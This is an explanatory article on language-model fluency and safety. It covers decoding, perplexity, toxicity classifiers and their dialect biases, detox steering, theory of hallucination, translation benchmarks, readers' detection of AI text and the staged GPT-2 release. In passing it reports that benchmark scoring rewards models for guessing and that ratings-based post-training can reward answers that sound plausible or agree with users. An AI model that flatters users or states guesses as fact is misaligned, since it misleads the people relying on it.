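# Fluent text from pretrained language models, and the trade-off between fluency and safety

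## How a language model writes, and how fluency and safety are measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The word "road" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its fluency. People use language models to summarise, translate, converse, argue and tell stories, but they can also use them to write abuse, false news or scams, and developers try to suppress such text. This has led to disputes over whether fluent machine text is dangerous because it is fluent, and whether making a model safe makes its writing worse. Much of the evidence on both questions relies on scores for how well a text reads and how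 harmful it is, and the most common scores have serious faults.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". To write, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The rule for picking matters a great deal.

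In an invented example, a model continuing "The dog ran across the" gives a probability of 0.40 to "road", 0.25 to "street", 0.20 to "field" and 0.10 to "yard". The remaining 0.05 is spread over tens of thousands of other tokens, including "soup" and "although". Every token gets some probability because the formula that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains.

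The obvious rule is to pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. It gives "road", which is a reasonable choice, but over a page the text drifts into stock phrases and then into a loop, such as "the dog ran across the road, the dog ran across the road". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain why such loops persist in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next more probable. They used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. When they gave it a news item about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation, the text ended with the name of a Mexican university repeated over and over.

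Pure sampling, which draws at random from all the probabilities, has a different problem, because it sometimes picks very unlikely tokens. In the example, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If every later step carries the same risk, the chance of generating 20 tokens without an unlikely one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An unlikely token such as "soup" also harms the text after it, because the model uses it to predict everything that follows. With pure sampling, the unicorn story turned into an interview about "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a story about stranded whales came to include an animal called the "umidauda".

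Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which removes the tail of the distribution before the draw. The user sets a threshold *p*, say 0.9, and the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. "Road", "street" and "field" reach only 0.85, so the program adds "yard", which brings the total to 0.95. It sets the probability of every other token, including "soup", to zero, divides the four remaining probabilities by 0.95 so that they sum to one again (0.42, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.11), and draws from those four tokens.

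The size of the nucleus changes with the context. It may hold a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "She went out and bought a". An older method, top-*k* sampling, keeps the same number of tokens in every context, so a number small enough for the first sentence makes the second dull. Many systems also have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. A low temperature brings the result closer to that of greedy decoding, including its repetitive loops.

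### Fluency and perplexity

Fluency is the degree to which a text is grammatical, coherent and natural to read, whatever its content. It is separate from accuracy, usefulness and persuasiveness, and evidence about one of these properties is not evidence about the others. "The Great Fire of London broke out in 1766" is fluent but wrong, since the fire was in 1666. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, prompted a chat model to tell a secret and got the reply "I don't have secrets to share", which is well formed but doesn't do what the prompt asked. Fluency also differs from persuasiveness, because an elegant leaflet may change nobody's mind and a misspelled message that seems to come from a relative may still persuade its reader to send money.

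The usual automatic stand-in for fluency is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each token actually in the text, averages the negative logarithms, and undoes the logarithm at the end:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their average is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means a less surprising text, and 1 is the minimum.

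Garbled text surprises a model, so a very high perplexity is often a warning. A low one is much harder to interpret. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods, using GPT-2 both to write and to score, and compared them with human text:

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
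| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding produces text with much lower perplexity than human text, but nearly three quarters of its passages end in a loop. Human writers do not always pick the most predictable word, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They argue that a good decoding method should come close to the perplexity of human text rather than minimize it. That target is more sensible, but meeting it is weak evidence of quality by itself, because *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a sampling method designed to produce poor text with the same perplexity as human text.

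Perplexity is still an unreliable measure of fluency with newer models. Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with judged fluency across 48 combinations of a model and a method for changing its output, and found a rank correlation of zero. A repetitive passage that began "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29. The well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31, partly because it is short and gives the model little context to predict from. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) lists punctuation and text length among the factors that affect perplexity, and combines it with a measure of varied wording to offset the low scores it gives repetitive text.

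In the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a much cruder statistic, did better, with a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It probably worked because the bad texts were mostly loops. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would also score very well.

Perplexity also depends on the model that does the scoring. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model as the scorer, because changing a model's output may also distort the probabilities it assigns. The 4.29 for the carrot example and the table's 12.38 for human text come from different scorers, so they are not comparable.

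A model can also have nearly perfect perplexity on text that it gets wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. Their result covers a broad class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model copies some endless string correctly and with complete certainty, however much of it the prompt contains, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity on them approaches 1, the perfect score. Changing one digit in a very long string barely alters the model's predictions, so the model gets that digit wrong, but perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one error hardly affects it. If 999 tokens have probability 0.999 and one has probability 0.01, the perplexity is about 1.006. The proof concerns copying, but the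 same arithmetic applies to a long, fluent article with one wrong date. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity only as a supporting measure, because it tracks fluency and not meaning.

### Human ratings

The alternative is to ask readers how typical a text seems. Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 such ratings for each of 200 texts from every generation method, and combined them with the model's probabilities so that monotonous output would also score lower. On the resulting scale, where higher is better, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67.

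*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) uses native speakers' ratings of about 16,600 machine rewrites of toxic sentences in nine languages. The raters marked each rewrite as fluent, partially fluent or not fluent. They judged separately whether it kept the meaning and which version was more toxic, so fluency could not make up for lost meaning. An automatic score that counts letter sequences shared with a human rewrite had almost no correlation with the fluency ratings in five of the languages, including English, perhaps because a good rewrite can use different words.

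Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a large language model rate texts instead. Macocco and colleagues had a model rate fluency from 0 (unnatural, incomprehensible or repetitive) to 2 (almost perfect), then scored some of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The human and model scores matched on 1,004 of 1,188 texts and differed by two points on only 15. That is decent agreement, though the human raters also ran the study.

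The three-point scale itself is a bigger worry. Chat models scored close to 2 almost regardless of what the experimenters did to them. The scale shows when prose has become incoherent, but the score will hardly change when a good paragraph becomes a dull one, so a finding that some method "preserves fluency" may mean only that the text stayed coherent.

### Toxicity scores and their biases

Researchers have most often measured safety by toxicity, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that readers would find a text rude, abusive or hateful. A classifier is a program that learns to sort texts from examples that people have labelled. For years the standard one was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset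 Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to rerun measurements made with it.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used Perspective to build a test that many later studies adopted. A model continues 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and Perspective scores the continuations. They counted a text as toxic if its score was above 0.5, and checked the scores against their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of the web texts and 80 per cent of the texts by GPT-2, so it was less reliable on machine-written text.

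It is also doubtful that the score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which no real collection resembles. If a score of 0.9 is the correct probability in that collection, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.32 in a collection where one text in twenty is toxic. This hardly matters for ranking texts, but it affects any claim about how often a model writes something toxic.

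The best-documented fault is bias against dialects. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity of 6 per cent and the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95 per cent. They also trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. One of these classifiers wrongly marked 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Some of the bias came from the human labellers. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average offensiveness rating of the African American English tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found the same problem in a newer tool, a popular open classifier that scored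 African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

Mentions of minorities cause similar errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the classifier rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, because words for minorities appear so often in the abusive examples it learned from. Classifiers also rate some abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97, and they report that classifiers systematically miss hatred expressed without slurs. So when a language model's toxicity score improves, the model may have stopped insulting people, or it may just have stopped writing in dialect and mentioning gay people.

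Scores from different years are not comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number of toxic openings by 49 per cent. An apparent gain in safety between two papers may therefore come from a change in the classifier. Some researchers also trained their methods for reducing toxicity on Perspective's labels and then used Perspective to score the results, so reproducing the classifier's mistakes counted as success.

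### Harms that a toxicity score misses

People call machine text dangerous because of four kinds of harm: abuse, falsehood, manipulation (getting people to believe or do things by exploiting them) and fraud. A toxicity score measures only abuse, and mainly abuse that is openly worded. It can miss a false medical claim that is politely worded, or a scam, which usually has to be polite to work.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is a step in grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A score based on the words alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the words are identical.

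Newer guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, are less literal than keyword lists but still generally judge messages less accurately than people do. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a safety vendor, tested how well five open systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. These results offer little evidence about fraud or manipulation, because the researchers know of no public test set with such matched pairs for scams, coercion or grooming in any language.

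### Changing what a model writes

Post-training trains a pretrained model further, on examples or ratings, to follow instructions and avoid harm. Steering changes a model's output without retraining it, by adjusting its token probabilities or its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) as it writes. For example, in *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) record the activations for toxic sentences and for harmless paraphrases of them, average the difference, and add a multiple of that average to selected parts of the model at each step. Either approach can make the prose worse while reducing toxicity, so researchers need a way to measure how much else has changed.

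The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) when x is drawn from P, and its units are called nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If Q is spread evenly over a set of tokens and P evenly over only half of them, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

In a version of their method that retrains parts of the model, Wang and colleagues add a KL penalty to keep the writing fluent. Macocco and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much a change to the model alters the frequency of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A small divergence means that little has changed in whatever the researchers compared, which is reassuring only if the original text was good.

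## Why pretraining makes one model fluent at so many tasks

### Scarce examples and plentiful text

For most of the 2010s, developers built a separate program for each language task. A translation program learned from sentences paired with their translations, and a summarising program from articles paired with summaries. People have to write or collect these pairs, called labelled examples, so each task has far fewer of them than there is ordinary text. A program trained only on the pairs must learn German spelling, grammar and idiom from the same limited examples that teach it to translate into German. With pretraining, it first learns most of the language from ordinary text.

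Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, measured how much pretraining helps translation. They trained one language model on English news and another on German news, each with more than a billion tokens. They then copied the learned settings of both into a translation program and trained it on about 4 million English sentences paired with German translations. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. With all the pairs, the pretrained program scored 2.0 points higher than the same program without pretraining. With only 20 per cent of the pairs, the gap was 3.8 points. These differences were large for the time, since the pretrained program beat the best earlier single system by 1.3 points.

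Pretraining helped because it added extra text. When Ramachandran and colleagues pretrained the two language models only on the sentences in the translation pairs, the translation score fell as far as it did without any pretraining. Pretraining on Wikipedia still worked well, even though Wikipedia is not news.

The researchers also tested the models on summarization, for which they had fewer than 300,000 examples. A human evaluator rated 200 pairs of summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which. The pretrained model scored higher in 83 pairs and lower in 29, and the rest were ties. Repetition appeared in 68 of its summaries, about a third, compared with 109 from the model without pretraining. Pretraining on this scale was therefore still far from producing reliably fluent text.

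### Tasks as text to continue

Ramachandran and colleagues still needed labelled pairs and a separate program for each task. OpenAI tried to avoid both with GPT-2, as *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains. A translation program estimates P(output | input), the probability of a translation given a sentence. A program for many tasks has to estimate P(output | input, task). If the prompt expresses both the task and the input in words, this is the probability of a continuation, which any language model already computes.

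The web contains many demonstrations of tasks such as translation and summarisation. People quote a French saying and then explain it in English, or post a long story and finish with "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. A model that predicts these explanations and summaries well must have some ability to translate or summarise.

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by putting "TL;DR:" after each one and letting the model continue. They prompted it to translate by giving it English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The results were poor. The summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and the translations scored only 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 in the other direction. But nobody had trained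 GPT-2 to translate. They had even tried to remove foreign-language pages from its training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It scored 21.2 BLEU translating French into English when the prompt only described the task, and 39.2 when the prompt also contained worked examples. The examples did not change the model, because they were just part of the text it continued. With other prompts, the same model corrected grammar, answered questions and wrote news articles. Chat models have since had post-training as well, so a user can simply ask for a translation, but the model still answers by extending the text of the conversation one token at a time.

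### What a low loss guarantees

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training a model only to predict the next token is enough for it to get longer stretches of text right too. This isn't obvious, because text can be plausible over short spans but incoherent over longer ones. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can produce text that sounds right over three words and makes no sense over ten. Small errors might also build up as a text gets longer.

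Their proof relies on the idea of a distinguisher, which is a test for telling a model's text from real text. The test reads the beginning of a document and the next *k* tokens, and either flags those tokens or doesn't. It might flag a verb that disagrees with its subject, a phrase that repeats itself, or a sum with the wrong answer. To score the test, take a real document and stop at some position. Let the model write the next *k* tokens, and compare how often the test flags them with how often it flags the *k* tokens that really came next. The average difference over all positions and documents is the test's advantage:

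advantage = average of [ P(test flags the model's *k* tokens) − P(test flags the real *k* tokens) ].

An advantage of 0 means that the test can't distinguish the model's text from real text, and an advantage of 1 means that it flags all of the model's text and no real text. Cao and Vempala point out that many ordinary evaluations fit this definition, including checks for correctness, factuality and logical coherence.

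Training aims to lower the next-token loss, which is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on real text. Even a perfect model has some loss, equal to the entropy of the text, because text is not entirely predictable. Any loss above this minimum equals the KL divergence of the model's distribution over documents from the real one, divided by the number of tokens in a document.

The central step of the proof, which Cao and Vempala call boosting, uses any test that can distinguish the model's text from real text to improve the model. Suppose that a test checks 20 tokens for repeated phrases. At every position, it flags 10 per cent of the text the model generates and none of the real text, so its advantage is 0.1. Boosting divides the text into blocks of 20 tokens, multiplies the model's probability for each flagged block by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and rescales the probabilities so that they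 sum to one. The share of flagged blocks falls from 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent, and every other block becomes about 1 per cent more likely. Real text contains no flagged blocks, so the new model gives it a higher probability. The loss falls by about 0.0096 nats per block, or 0.0005 nats per token.

Most real tests sometimes flag real text too. Cao and Vempala proved that a test with advantage α allows a reduction in loss of at least α²/4*k* per token, which is 0.000125 nats in this example. That is tiny, but the step can be repeated as long as some test still succeeds.

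A model whose loss can't fall any further must therefore pass every such test, even if its developers don't know what the tests are. The new model is the old one plus the test and some bookkeeping, so it is only slightly larger. If training a slightly larger model lowers the loss by less than ε²/4*k*, then no test up to the chosen size has an advantage above ε, because such a test would have made a larger reduction possible.

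They do need to find a size at which the loss has stopped falling. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. For *k* = 20 and ε = 0.1, the loss can therefore fall by 0.000125 nats at most about 87,000 times. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a list ten times that long, so the chance that the next size up brings such a fall is at most one in ten. Training two models is therefore usually enough. The size they need depends on *k*, ε and the size of the tests, but not on the length of the documents.

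In theory, one model can be fluent at many tasks because any fault that a small test can detect also raises the next-token loss. Training to lower that loss therefore counters many faults at once, including grammatical errors, repeated phrases and unclosed quotation marks.

A simpler inequality gives a rough idea of how close a model has to be:

advantage ≤ √( (*k*/2*n*) × KL ),

where *n* is the number of tokens in a document and KL is the divergence of the model's documents from real ones. If the divergence is 0.001 nats per token, KL is 0.001*n*, and *n* cancels. For *k* = 20, the right-hand side is √(20 × 0.001 / 2) = √0.01 = 0.1. No test that reads 20 tokens, however large, can then have an advantage of more than 0.1. An excess of 0.001 nats corresponds to a perplexity only 0.1 per cent above the lowest possible, so this is a demanding standard. At 0.1 nats per token the bound is 1,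 which every test satisfies anyway, and the same happens at 0.001 nats if the test reads 2,000 tokens. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English text, so nobody can say how close current models are.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a working memory forward, but most current language models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a model of a given size, which real training methods don't guarantee. The models in the proof may also be impossibly slow, because a boosted model computes its probabilities by going through every possible continuation of *k* tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and *k* = 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations.

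Cao and Vempala think that some of this loss is unavoidable. Their example is a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A small test can check an answer by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. But finding the factors of a very large number is, as far as anyone knows, intractable, so a practical model will fail the test in such cases.

The definition of advantage limits the theorem in two more ways. The *k* tokens follow real text, so unless *k* is very large, the guarantee doesn't directly cover the tenth page of a story the model wrote by itself. The advantage is also an average over all positions. If one passage in 10,000 is a translation, a model could get every translation wrong, and a test that detects these errors would have an advantage of only 0.0001. The theorem therefore explains general fluency much better than skill at any rare task. The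 evidence for skill at translation and summarizing is still mostly experimental.

### Why fluent text can be false

A model that matches the distribution of real text will also match its errors, since people write many false things. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that such a model would still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

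Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953. By that estimate, the chance that the next such statement would concern somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. So a model that matches real text must make about 20 per cent of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess those dates, and about 364 in 365 of those statements will be false, though they will read just like the true ones.

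A model could avoid this by repeating only birthdays from its training text, but it would then predict new text badly. Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that statements it assigns the same probability turn up as often as it predicts. Training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives some group of statements too much probability can lower its loss by giving them less, which is the same kind of correction as the boosting step.

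The argument doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong or misstate facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles often appear more than once, so invented references, one of the best-known faults of chat models, need another explanation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing writing with the yes-or-no task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely writes errors must give them little probability, so it would also judge statements well. Therefore, if judging statements is hard, the model must write errors. Leaving aside some small corrections, its error rate in writing is at least twice its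 error rate in judging, when half the test statements are valid and half are errors. If the available training text leaves 10 per cent of the judgements wrong, the model will write falsehoods at least about 20 per cent of the time. This version of the argument covers errors from several causes, including facts that are too rare and models that are too simple for the pattern they have to learn.

Vempala is an author of all three papers, which do not contradict each other. Cao and Vempala assume the lowest possible loss on the whole distribution of text, while the birthday argument depends on a limited sample. A test that caught every wrong birthday would also have to store all the birthdays, which would make it very large, and the theorem covers only tests of limited size. Checking grammar takes a much smaller test, and a model sees examples of grammar in every sentence.

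Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have given models little reason to do so, because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 50 per cent. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored, rather than just adding more tests for hallucination.

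### The quality of translations and summaries

The best-known translation contest is WMT, where researchers compare systems on new texts each year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. The organisers chose difficult source texts where they had enough to choose from, and professional annotators judged the translations for 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model, did best among the machines in 14 of the 15. The organisers also entered human translations, which reached the top group in only six pairs. In the other nine, the annotators preferred at least one machine to the human translations entered, though the best translators might have done better.

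The contest also showed how unreliable automatic scores have become. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it considerably lower. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that translation systems still make. Their contributors wrote texts that are hard to translate, each with a correct translation and rules describing what a translation must get right. They showed each text to as many as ten systems and accepted it only if all but two failed. The benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all produced Czech sentences that used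 a feminine word for the nurses, who must be men.

Zouhar and colleagues then had language models check translations of 911 of the hardest texts against the rules. They also asked 22 bilingual annotators to rate a smaller sample from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them:

| Translations by | Texts that pass all the rules | Rating without the rules | Rating with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
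| Human contributors | 90–99.9% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The ranges cover six checking models. These pass rates don't show how well the models handle everyday translation, because the contributors chose difficult texts and wrote both the human translations and the rules. The ratings are more informative. Annotators rated Gemini only about four points below the human translations before they saw the rules, and 23 points below afterwards. They may have missed some errors at first, or seeing the rules may have made them take certain errors more seriously. Zouhar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but both could be true.

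The six language models that rated the translations without the rules did worse than the annotators, and all six scored Gemini's translations above the human ones. Yet showing models the rules before they translated raised the average pass rate from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. Some of the rules give away the answer, but the size of the increase suggests that the models can usually write a correct translation and mostly fail to identify what makes the text difficult.

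Language models are also poor at recognising machine translation. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that, without worked examples in the prompt, they generally identified fewer than 30 per cent of machine translations into English. They were much better at recognising human translations, largely because they tended to label any fluent text as human.

There is less evidence on summaries, and it is older. Subbiah and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise unpublished short stories and asked the stories' writers to check the summaries. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), the writers found mistakes about the story in more than half of them. This is a good design because writers know their own stories better than any other judge, and unpublished stories can't have been in the models' training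 data. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the current error rate may be much lower.

### Telling a model's text from a person's

Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise news articles of about 200 words written by GPT-3. Readers were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 86 per cent for articles by a deliberately bad model. Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news articles by people and by six language models, and their judgements of the two kinds didn't reliably differ. Each participant made only about two judgements, so the study can't rule out that a few readers are good at telling them apart.

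People do somewhat better with other kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75 per cent. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, an online test with genuine and machine-written reviews, had recorded 7,066 scored responses by July 2026, with a mean score of 9.71 out of 15, or about 65 per cent. These results don't show how readers recognised the machine-written texts. They may have noticed a lack of fluency, or prose that was too tidy for an ordinary customer review.

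In August 2026 newspapers reported that readers prefer stories by AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) names the researchers as Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, who published the study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that either a person or an AI had written the story, but this was sometimes false.

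In an earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, 1,498 readers rated the machine's writing as higher in quality and more absorbing, but they rated either kind of story higher if they believed a person had written it. In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better than others, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

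Three stories are too few to represent human fiction, even with so many readers, and three better ones might have reversed the result. An informal test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence also used few stories. He posted eight on his blog, each about 350 words long, four by AI and four by well-known, award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author* reports that the 964 people who voted couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. The voters were self-selected, and very short stories leave little room for the faults of plot and consistency that a longer one might expose.

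The preference for stories with a human label has stronger evidence. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants gave poems and stories by ChatGPT lower ratings if they believed a machine had written them. The researchers varied the point of view, the tone and their description of the AI, but Justin Berg, one of them, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing reliably reduced the effect. Ratings of quality therefore depend partly on what readers believe about the author, so a fair comparison of the prose has to hide who wrote it or vary the label independently, as Sears and Weisberg did.

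The choice of readers also matters. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) asked 28 readers with training from postgraduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare excerpts by people and by models in the style of well-known authors. When the models were only prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of roughly eight to one on quality. The general readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, choosing them in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. They also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on quality on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, against 0.41 for the trained readers.

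In 2025, a prompted model could write prose that most people found at least as good as a professional's, though expert readers still saw a clear difference. After researchers trained a model on the complete works of the author it was to imitate, the expert readers preferred its excerpts too.

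## Two disputes: whether fluency is dangerous, and whether safety lowers quality

Language models can now write prose that most readers rate as highly as a professional's, at almost no cost. People disagree about whether this is dangerous in itself. They also disagree about whether developers can stop a model from writing harmful text without making the rest of its writing worse. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though commentators often treat them as a single quarrel between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

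### Polish as a signal

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluency is a hazard because readers still trust it even though it has become easy to produce. The argument starts from costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Articulate prose once took education and editing, so it was imperfect evidence that the writer was competent. Readers also use how easily they can read a text, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a cue to whether it is true. Language models let experts and fabricators alike produce polished prose with little effort, so readers who still rely on polish will believe more falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues call this the Fluency Trap.

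In an invented example, half the people who write about a medical topic understand it. Of those who do, 80 per cent write polished prose, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. A polished article then has an 80 per cent chance of coming from someone who understands the topic. If a language model lets everyone write polished prose, the chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as for an article picked at random. A reader who still assumes 80 per cent will trust polished articles far too much.

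The argument assumes that readers are slow to adjust. If they quickly learn to ignore polish, it no longer deceives them, but they still lose a useful clue, and competent writers lose a way to show their competence. Zhang and colleagues also blame post-training that uses human ratings, which can reward answers for sounding plausible or agreeing with the user rather than for being true.

### The staged release of GPT-2

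OpenAI acted on a similar worry about cost in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but OpenAI released only a much smaller version, without the training code or the dataset of 8 million web pages. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). More generally, it worried that such technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content".

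On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 wrote something reasonable only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, as Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had long made it easy to fake pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

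OpenAI then released larger versions in stages to give people time to study each one before the next. The version with 355 million parameters came out in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

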